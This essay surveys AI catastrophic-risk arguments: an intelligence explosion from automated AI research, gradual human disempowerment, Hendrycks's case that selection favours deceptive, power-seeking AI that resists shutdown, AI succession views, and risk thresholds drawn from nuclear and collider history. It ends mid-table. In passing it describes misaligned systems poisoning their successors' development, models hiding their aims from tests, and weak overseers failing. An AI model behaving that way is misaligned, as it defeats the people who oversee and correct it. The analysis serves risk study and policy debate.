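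Chan and colleagues base their estimate of the feedback's strength on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated λ divided by β in three areas of AI research. Progress accelerates if this ratio is above 1, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. If the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster than today about a year and a half after full automation.

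The 90% intervals around these estimates run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three allow for progress that fades. The ratio may be too high, because the data come from years in which companies were buying far more chips, and some gains credited to better ideas may have depended on those chips. But most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which would make the ratio too low. Chan and colleagues disclose all this and describe the evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. It supports their conclusion that an explosion is possible, but it would not support a confident forecast of one, and they don't make one.

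They expect three kinds of danger. First, capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt. AI might, for example, speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Second, as people do less of the research, they could lose the expertise to notice faults, and a misaligned system might then "poison" the development of its successors. Third, a company or state with a small lead could turn it into a decisive one.

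The paper does not call for a pause. Chan and colleagues want governments first to require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast efficiency improves, and how they divide their spending between people, experiments and automated researchers. Outside evaluators might work inside companies, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants. The paper says governments should also consider limits on how fast capabilities may rise, isolated environments for risky tests, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. To reduce the risk of conflict between countries, it suggests war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. It also recommends emergency plans to help society adapt to one.

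They warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. A more immediate weakness is that the paper does not specify what level of automation or speed would be enough to bring the preparations into force as evidence emerges. They admit that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is tricky.

### How much research AI already does

Much of the urgency comes from the companies' own reports. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. According to GovAI's summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research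 tasks that would take its staff days.

If AI did that 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took people as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26%. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. AI's share of the work can rise while those results stay flat, because companies will hand over the easier work first.

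Estimates of how much AI helps its users vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a figure of roughly 4 times from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, and people are not very good at judging their own productivity.

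Cunningham and colleagues used such reports to estimate whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating with no further growth in human labour or training compute. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the compute needed for a given capability matters in a predictable way. Their calculation can be put in four steps:

1. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year.
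2. Research inputs have also grown about threefold a year, so it has taken roughly three times the effort to get three times the efficiency.
3. A threefold gain in efficiency is worth about 7 points on the index.
4. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must make research roughly three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% per point since coding agents launched, about 60% of what the loop needs. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way, but that the gain per point has been rising and could cross the threshold soon. Chan and colleagues accept this. Their own tenfold speed-up describes what might happen after full automation, so the two results don't conflict.

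The gap between 9% and the 15% threshold is not a safe margin, because the threshold depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. Using it in the same formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If this means total research effort has grown faster than threefold a year, each improvement takes more effort than the calculation assumes, and the threshold is higher. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending.

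Some experienced researchers gave warnings before better data was available. Paul Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe, but in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Amodei also changed his mind that month, and gave AI's growing part in building its successors as one reason.

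### The Riemann proof and Wang's warning

A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made the prospect of AI doing AI research seem closer. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. It states that, apart from the negative even integers, the function equals zero only at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. Anthropic had made its stock market debut the day before the proof's release, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

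The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof were correct, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported. They had used several independent checking programs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems rest on Lean's three standard axioms and no other unproven assumptions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The result also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

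In December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Mathematicians have little reason left to doubt that it is correct, but they may need years to learn why it works.

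Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will greatly affect the future. He considers the Riemann Hypothesis perhaps the most intellectually demanding problem people have devised, and AI research much less so. If AI can help prove the hypothesis, he reasoned, it will be clever enough to automate all of AI research. He sees the remaining gaps as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", as quoted by Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*.

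The proof is strong evidence that AI can do extremely hard reasoning, but it doesn't show that automated AI research is imminent. Claude did not work alone, since Alpöge chose the promising approach before Claude outpaced him. A proof also needs no laboratory, and Lean can check each step exactly, whereas AI research requires compute for experiments whose results are often noisy. Wang lists experimentation as a remaining gap, and it is one of the main bottlenecks that could keep the feedback loop from sustaining itself.

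People also couldn't check a new AI system the way the Lean community checked the proof. Mathlib already contained an exact statement of what Alpöge had to prove, so the community could certify 17 million lines that nobody fully understood. Nobody has written an equally exact statement of what it means for a more capable successor to be safe.

Wang warned that people would struggle to control AI that improved itself without limits, and rejected the idea that superintelligence is inevitable as lazy. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, largely agreed but complained that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene, Common Dreams reported. He proposed instead to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate an international agreement with China. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected the premise, writing that "there is no risk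 superintelligence is coming" and that the danger comes from the people who control the technology.

The next day, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang said that Mark Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories, including Meta's, to devote the vast majority of their compute to serving customers rather than to AI that improves itself. A binding rule of this kind would slow work on self-improving AI by deliberately keeping compute for experiments scarce. Zuckerberg's appeal is voluntary, however, so it does little to restrain a company that expects to win by ignoring it.

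## Human replacement without a rebellion

Human replacement means AI taking over the roles people hold in work, culture and government until people no longer shape outcomes. Companies under competitive pressure might hand control to AI without any system disobeying anyone. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that AI could take control against people's wishes or people could give it away. He calls the second "the much more positive version" but still counts it as a loss.

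"Replacement" has a narrow and a wide meaning, and people debating AI often switch between them. In the narrow meaning, a machine takes someone's job. A translator who loses her job can still vote, own a house and sue her former employer, so mass unemployment alone would not end human influence. In the wide meaning, AI succeeds humanity as a species. Aguirre warns that superhuman AI could become "a replacement species". People could also lose their influence but still live comfortably.

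The argument that people will lose influence has four steps:

1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people in some role.
2. Organisations that keep people in the role lose to competitors that don't.
3. Decisions follow the work, because people who no longer do the work stop understanding it.
4. Institutions that no longer need people stop serving them.

If AI replaces people in enough roles, people as a whole stop shaping outcomes. Aguirre points out that present safeguards would not prevent this. AI companies can train their chatbots to refuse to help with a bomb, but employers would replace workers by using AI in ways those companies permit and profit from.

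### Wages when AI is better at everything

Hawking made the argument briefly in a BBC interview, which the Associated Press' *Hawking* (2014) reported that December. He said that advanced AI would redesign itself ever faster, while people, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded", as Imperial College London quotes him. This contrast is too simple, because people compete through tools and schools, which improve much faster than genes. Human brains have changed little in ten thousand years, yet people have gone from flint tools to spacecraft. Hawking is right only if AI surpasses what people can do with the best tools available, including AI.

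*We won't ever be silicon slaves, insists an AI expert* replied to Hawking that there are strong grounds for thinking computers will never replicate all human cognitive faculties. But a machine doesn't need all of them to replace a worker. One that translates contracts well can take a translator's job even if it can't understand jokes.

Economists have an objection that grants Hawking much more. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage suggests that people can keep working even if AI is better at everything, because an AI system that spends an hour on one task can't spend the same hour on another. Take a world with two kinds of work:

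| | Pages translated per hour | Small programs written per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system | 400 | 100 |
| One person | 4 | 0.1 |

The AI system is 100 times as productive as a person at translation and 1,000 times as productive at programming. If 100 people translate for an hour, they free one AI system to write 100 programs. If they wrote programs themselves, they would finish 10. Total output is therefore highest when people translate and AI writes programs.

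Ricardo's law does not determine what the translators earn. Customers won't pay a person more than the AI price for four pages, which take her an hour, so her hourly wage can be at most one hundredth of the price of an hour of AI. Suppose a translator works 160 hours a month and needs $1,600 for food, housing and other necessities, or $10 an hour.

| Price of one hour of AI | Most a translator can earn per hour | Can she live on it? |
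|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $50 | Yes |
| $1,000 | $10 | Just |
| $80 | $0.80 | No |
| $5 | $0.05 | No |

At $80, she still has work and both sides still gain from the trade, but she cannot live on her wage. In this example, people keep a living wage only if an hour of AI stays expensive. It would if chips or electricity were so scarce that companies with more valuable uses bid up the price. But if an hour costs $80 to supply and sells for $1,000, investors have a strong reason to build more data centres, which brings the price down. Those data centres would also compete with people for land and energy, so the $10 might rise.

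Some jobs have no such ceiling because the customer wants a person. Chess programs have been able to beat the best human players for years, but people still pay to watch grandmasters. Care, teaching and entertainment may have many jobs like this, although their wages would fall if everyone who lost other work moved into them.

Rising wages would not refute the argument, at least for a while. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which wages rise before they collapse. AI that does nine tenths of a job can make the person who does the last tenth more valuable, and that person's wage falls only when AI can do the last tenth too.

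The labour-market evidence so far is ambiguous. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. This might be an early stage of replacement, since a firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, or technology companies might be making up for having hired too many people a few years earlier.

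Employment at the AI companies is evidence against replacement. AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, yet the frontier companies still employ thousands of people. Those employees may be like the worker who does the last tenth of a job, so the fact that they still have jobs doesn't show how long people will keep doing that tenth. Both pieces of evidence are also about jobs, and are of little use for judging whether people are losing influence.

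### How a manager comes to click "yes"

At a hypothetical furniture chain, a purchasing manager decides how many sofas and tables to buy. In the first year, an AI system suggests 100 orders a week and she changes 20 of them. The firm later finds that, of every 20 changes, 6 improved on the system's suggestion and 14 made things worse. In the second year she changes very few, and the firm asks her to look only at orders above $50,000.

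In the third year, a rival lets its system reorder every hour as prices move. The furniture chain can't match this while its orders wait for a weekly meeting, so it lets its own system negotiate with suppliers and pay them from the company account. The manager now gets 400 approval requests a day, about one a minute, and she clicks "yes". When she retires, the firm doesn't replace her, and nobody who remains knows the suppliers or could do the ordering without the system.

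Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines much the same happening in advertising. Staff check the AI's work carefully at first, but stop after months or years of finding nothing to correct. Managers then find it more efficient to ask for "a new marketing campaign" than to describe each advertisement, and the AI gets access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire so that it can carry out its plans.

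Each of the furniture chain's decisions is reasonable from its own point of view, and its system always does what the chain wants. The owners also keep some control, since they can set a budget, buy a different system or close the shops, much as Aguirre's slow executive could reserve a few large decisions for herself. But going back to human purchasing gets more expensive every year, because the chain loses the people who know how to do it.

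Competent human review is like insurance, and firms will buy less of it than everyone else would like. Suppose that a manager's review costs $100,000 a year and prevents one disaster a century, which would cost the firm $5 million and other people $45 million. The firm drops the review because it is worth only $50,000 a year to the firm, even though it is worth $500,000 a year to the firm and everyone else combined.

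Governments already require licensed pilots and doctors partly for similar reasons, and they could require human approval of important decisions by AI. The law would have to ensure that reviewers have the time and skill to judge decisions, not just sign them, or it would only produce more managers who approve an order a minute. This option weakens the claim that firms that keep people must lose to competitors, because a rule that binds every firm in a market puts none at a disadvantage. But such rules don't bind firms abroad, and competition between states makes them harder to agree on.

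### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks argues that competition will also change what AI systems are like. Natural selection, he notes, can work without genes as long as individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies adapt them to different tasks, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever sells. He expects the most successful systems to be deceptive, seek power, and make themselves hard to switch off.

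In one of Hendrycks's examples, a company tells its AI agents "don't get caught breaking the law", while others tell theirs never to break it. An agent with the looser instruction has more options, so it should usually perform better. If 1% of agents start with the looser instruction and multiply 10% faster than the rest in each generation, they make up half of all agents after about 48 generations. That takes 12 years if a generation lasts three months, but only seven weeks if it lasts a day. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually take minutes, which would support Hawking's remark about slow biological evolution.

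The word "selfish" makes the conclusion sound more alarming than it is. Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that helps a system spread, often at others' expense, whatever the system intends. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, adds the case of an AI that helps people develop cleverer systems that happen to be harder to interpret. A combine harvester would also count as selfish, since it sold well and put farm workers out of work. The prediction that selfish AI will spread is therefore partly true by definition, unlike the much more important prediction that deceptive AI will spread.

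Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild, because breeders choose the traits they want and buyers of AI will presumably want obedience. They agree with Hendrycks, however, that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision could be very dangerous.

The comparison with breeding is a good answer for traits that buyers can see, but a weaker one for deception, because a system that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is. Courts can also change the outcome. If fines made the looser agents spread 10% more slowly than the rest instead of 10% faster, their share would shrink from 1% towards nothing. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection, and much of his paper is about ways to counteract that selection. His argument is therefore stronger as a case for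 strict liability and inspection than as a forecast.

### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit and colleagues examine the claim that institutions will stop serving people they no longer need. They think economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today because people have explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on human labour and thought, which gives people informal influence. A factory owner has to pay workers, and a government has to keep enough soldiers and officials willing to carry out its orders. If AI does this work, people lose that informal influence first, and the explicit controls may weaken afterwards because people have less power to enforce them.

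They distinguish relative from absolute economic disempowerment. In the relative kind, people control a shrinking share of a growing economy but may still be richer than before. In the absolute kind, people can no longer secure what they need, like the translator earning 80 cents an hour. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark says that robots with arms and legs can replace all human workers, and that what used to be wages would go to the owners of the machines.

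Culture also depends on people. So far, songs and ideologies have needed people to invent them and pass them on, which somewhat limits how much they can harm people, though wars of religion suggest that the limit is loose. Aguirre fears that human culture would effectively end once nonhuman minds create, select or mediate nearly everything that most people read, watch and hear. People would still choose among these works, but AI would increasingly shape their tastes.

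Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about the state on rentier states, which live on income from something like oil rather than on taxes from a productive population. Such governments have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. A state that taxed a handful of AI companies might come to resemble them. It could also police its citizens with machines, so it would no longer depend on people who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

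These systems affect one another. Wealth from an AI-run economy can pay for lobbying and persuasion, which can lead to laws that favour still more automation. So people who lose influence in one system can't rely on the others to restore it.

The analogy with oil is useful but weaker than it seems. Norway had a working democracy before it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. Pensioners also complicate the argument. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies politicians fear them more than any other group, because they vote and own property. Influence evidently doesn't disappear as soon as someone's labour loses its value. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, most of whom have parents and expect to grow old. Nobody has seen what happens to voting rights in a country where hardly anyone's work is needed.

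Ownership and taxes could solve the problem of income. Suppose an economy of 100 units pays 60 to workers and 40 to owners. AI then triples the economy to 300 and cuts the workers' share to 5%, so they get 15 and the owners get 285. A 20% tax on the owners' income raises 57. If the government gives all of that to the workers, they have 72, more than the 60 they started with. The owners keep 228, still far more than their original 40.

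The difficulty is political, because people would have to pass such a levy and then keep defending it against owners who no longer need their labor. The best time to pass it is while strikes and elections still give people leverage. Laws that spread ownership widely before most jobs disappear would leave people with property to defend, a stronger position than relying on an allowance that the next government can cut. They might still lose influence if AI managed the property and they only approved its decisions, so spreading ownership addresses the fourth step better than the third.

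*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is open to question, because mass unemployment could bring down governments or leave companies without customers long before AI had taken over most roles. Such upheaval might stop the process, but it might also be a disaster itself. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the argument for gradual disempowerment, knows of no good solution, and thinks all the known options seem horrible. Wide ownership and liability law are less horrible than he suggests, but no country has yet tried them on nearly the necessary scale.

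### Would succession by AI be so bad?

Some researchers expect AI to replace humanity and do not mind. In his book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he said this was not oblivion. In a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, he said that robots would be a continuation of people and would no more mean their extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

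Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who helped found reinforcement learning, gave a talk called "AI Succession" in July 2023. He set out the reasoning in four parts when he spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
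3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to people enhanced by AI. In the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI*, he wrote that if AI is the inevitable next step in the universe's development, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he also questions whether AI systems must share human goals. According to Tegmark, Google co-founder Larry Page held a similar view, that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

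Even if all four parts of Sutton's argument are true, they show only that succession will happen at some point, not that it would be good or that anyone should hurry. Someone could accept all four and still want to delay AGI by fifty years, just as people go to the doctor even though everyone eventually dies.

A better case starts from human moral failure. People kept slaves for thousands of years and now keep billions of animals in factory farms, so it is not obvious that they should make every important decision forever. An essay in the newsletter of the research group Forethought argues for handing decisions to AI systems that reflect on philosophy, on the grounds that they would be more likely than people to answer moral questions correctly and less likely to commit a moral catastrophe. It answers the objection that this disenfranchises people by arguing that the default course would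 disenfranchise far more beings, in more serious ways. Anyone who agrees would still need a way to tell an AI with better values from one that argues well for worse values, and developers have no reliable test for this.

Aguirre's main reply is about consent. He does not rule out that people may one day create wise and powerful AI that is no longer a tool, but he wants humanity as a whole to decide this deliberately, and he objects that nearly everyone is left out of the discussion today. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) discusses AI that seizes power, but one of its examples also applies here. A basketball coach has a great deal of power over the players but does not disempower them, because they have agreed to it and gain from it. Humanity has not agreed to let a handful of companies build its successor.

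This also undermines the comparison with children. Parents decide to have their own children, who don't normally force the neighbours out of their home. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, recounts a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload their minds to computers. If uploading ever becomes possible, the host may make that choice for himself, but not for everybody else.

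Consent cannot settle everything, because eight billion people will never agree unanimously and Aguirre does not say how large a majority would be enough. Neither the successors nor people born after the decision could be asked. Still, nobody could plausibly claim that the current race to build AGI has anything close to general consent.

AI successors might feel nothing, or they might suffer. If they felt nothing, they could fill the galaxy with science and cities that no one would enjoy, which would be an enormous loss on any view that ties value to experience. Aguirre notes that no reliable theory of consciousness separates systems that can suffer from those that cannot, and that an AI's own reports about its experience are probably unreliable. Hendrycks adds that unchecked evolution would be bad for AI systems too, since it could trap them in endless arms races with one another.

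Hendrycks also answers the enthusiasts by accepting, for the sake of argument, that a civilisation of machines should spread across the universe. He estimates that slowing down would put at most a few galaxies out of its reach per year of delay. If the machines could reach 4 billion galaxies and lost three for each year of delay, a ten-year delay would lose them 30. But if that delay lowered the chance of ruining the whole future by just one in a million, it would save 4,000 galaxies on average. Someone who wants AI to inherit the universe therefore has good reason to want its builders to take their time.

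## How much risk is acceptable, and who must show that AGI is safe

Hendrycks's comparison of lost galaxies with a lower chance of ruin requires an estimate of that chance. Tegmark thinks companies should have to calculate it before they build superintelligence, so that their critics don't have to prove the danger first. He cites the physicists who built the first atomic bomb as an example.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

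At Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked a few fellow physicists what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to fuse. If that energy made more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon headed the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe meanwhile calculated that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in an interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

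Teller later made a more thorough calculation with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. They found no danger even with very generous estimates of the bomb's temperature, and their report stayed secret until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The day Oppenheimer feared he might blow up the world*. The Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the three also recommended further work and mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way.

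The number first appeared in 1959, in an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *American Weekly*. According to Kent, Compton said he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe rejected any such figure, writing that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", in a reply quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Kent found nothing in the physicists' report that could yield a probability, but he thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton never corrected Buck.

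The story is therefore a better example of checking before acting, and of deciding in advance what risk would be too high, than of calculating a probability. The physicists had something better than a probability, an argument that the catastrophe contradicted well-established physics. Nobody has a comparable argument about superintelligence. Compton's reported limit was still generous. Three in a million, multiplied by the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, gives about 7,000 expected deaths, which is the average toll if people could take the same risk many times.

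### Physicists review a collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it might create a black hole, and Wilczek, who co-wrote the 2014 article with Hawking, published a letter to reassure them. The letter also discussed strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more strangelets until they consumed the Earth. He called such a disaster "not plausible", but *The Black Hole Case* (2009) suggests that his letter set off the public scare.

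According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to report on the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* examined black holes, strangelets and a collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy. It gave theoretical reasons against all three and pointed out that similar collisions already happened in nature. Cosmic rays had caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface over five billion years without destroying the Moon. RHIC would cause about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. The physicists saw "no reason to delay" the collider, but they did not try to decide what level of risk would be acceptable.

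Kent objected to how physicists had presented the cosmic-ray evidence. That evidence only sets an upper bound on the risk, and the bound depends on assumptions about how strangelets behave. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz gave a main bound of two in a hundred million over ten years. Kent multiplied this by six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound from Jaffe and colleagues allowed for 60,000 expected deaths.

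Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero and that the theoretical arguments alone might be enough to show that RHIC was safe. But he argued that the bounds alone could not, because no government would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The Brookhaven panel had said in the first version of its review that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The panel withdrew such reassurances after Kent criticised them.

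He derived a stricter limit from British rules on nuclear waste, under which the yearly risk of an event that might kill about five people could not exceed one in a million. Six billion people are roughly a billion times as many, so the same standard would allow a yearly extinction risk of about one in 10¹⁵. Kent also estimated that about 10¹⁷ people might live over the next billion years, and counting them tightens the limit to one in 10²². He conceded that an experiment's benefits might justify taking more risk. He mainly asked that society agree on limits well before anyone needs them, and that experts with no stake in the experiment take part in the debate.

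The Brookhaven panel was probably right about the physics, even though the laboratory's director had chosen it. AI companies face a similar conflict of interest when they assess their own models, but they have far more money at stake and much weaker theory to rely on.

### When the calculation itself is wrong

Any published estimate of a risk assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the chance that it isn't:

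P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds about one in a million to the risk, a thousand times the report's own figure. A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is a modest allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

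Experts have made such mistakes even when they knew the stakes were high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model omitted a reaction involving lithium-7. Nielsen (2026) opens *Which Future?*, an essay on the risks of superintelligence, with this example.

The collider reviews also overlooked that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this. They corrected for it and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, but *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* disputes their reasoning.

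The formula matters most for AGI when a developer claims the risk is tiny. Suppose a company reports a risk of one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that its argument is seriously flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is 10%. The real risk is then about 0.5%, five thousand times the reported figure.

Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments, so that one still holds if another fails, and appointing a "red" team to argue that the danger is real. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. But two tests of the same model's behaviour may not be independent, because a model that hides its aims could pass both.

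### The Compton constant and other stated probabilities

Tegmark's "Compton constant" is the probability that people lose control of superintelligence. His research group has studied one plan for keeping control, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that such supervision often fails, and fails more often as the supervised system gets stronger. This finding is a reason to doubt the plan, but it is not an estimate of the Compton constant.

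Researchers have stated their own probabilities, often informally called "p(doom)". In the table, the figures for Hinton, LeCun and the forecasting site Metaculus come from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which took Hinton's and LeCun's from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. Hubinger's and Tegmark's come from CBS News, and Bengio's and Amodei's come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

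| Who | Stated probability | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | About 50% | "Doom", not further defined | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic | More than 10% | AI "could kill all humans" | Within the next decade |
| Max Tegmark | "Way above 50%" | People lose control | In the next few decades, if the race is "completely unfettered" |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given |
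| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | None given |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | About 3% | Extinction or near-extinction caused by AI | By 2100 |
| Yann LeCun | 0% | "Doom", not further defined | None given |

These are estimates of different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. People could lose control of AI and survive, while Amodei's estimate might include a catastrophe caused by people misusing AI. The period also matters. A risk of 10% in every decade would add up to 27% over thirty years, so Hubinger and Tegmark may disagree less than they appear to. Tegmark's figure is also for a race that nobody restrains, and he wants governments to restrain it.

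None of the figures comes with a model that others could check. An engineer who says that a cooling system will fail once in a million times can point to a main pump that fails once in a thousand starts and a separate backup that is equally reliable. Nobody has failure rates like these for alignment. Breaking the argument into steps helps only a little, because moderate disagreements about each step compound. With five steps, giving each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, produces a total of 33%, while giving each 60% produces 8%.

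The figures are poor measurements, but a decision may not need good ones. Scher and colleagues call accepting even a 10% chance of extinction "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks". For the true risk to be one in a million, an estimate of 10% would have to be too high by a factor of 100,000. Even Hubinger and Amodei, who work at a company building frontier AI, give figures of 10% or more.

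### What a year of delay costs

Waiting also has a downside, which the nuclear and collider comparisons tend to leave out. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since everyone now alive will eventually die and superintelligence might cure diseases and slow ageing. He considers only people who already exist, and concludes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".

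Suppose, for example, that a woman has 40 years left to live, but would live another 1,000 if superintelligence turned out well. If the only choice were between building it now and never building it, building it would increase her life expectancy as long as its chance of killing her was below 96%.

People who want a pause are usually proposing to wait, though, so the better comparison is between this year and next. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.2 billion. If AI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay costs 60 million lives. If the delay lowers the probability of extinction by *r*, it saves 8.2 billion × *r* lives on average. The two are equal when

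r = 60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0073

or about 0.7 percentage points. A year that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would be worth its cost to people now alive, and a year that cut it only to 9.5% would not. (The exact threshold is slightly lower, because AI that kills everyone prevents no deaths.)

The answer depends heavily on how many deaths AI would prevent and on whose lives count. The last column uses Kent's rough figure of 10¹⁷ future people.

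| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Reduction in risk that justifies a year's delay, counting people alive now | The same, counting future people |
|---|---|---|
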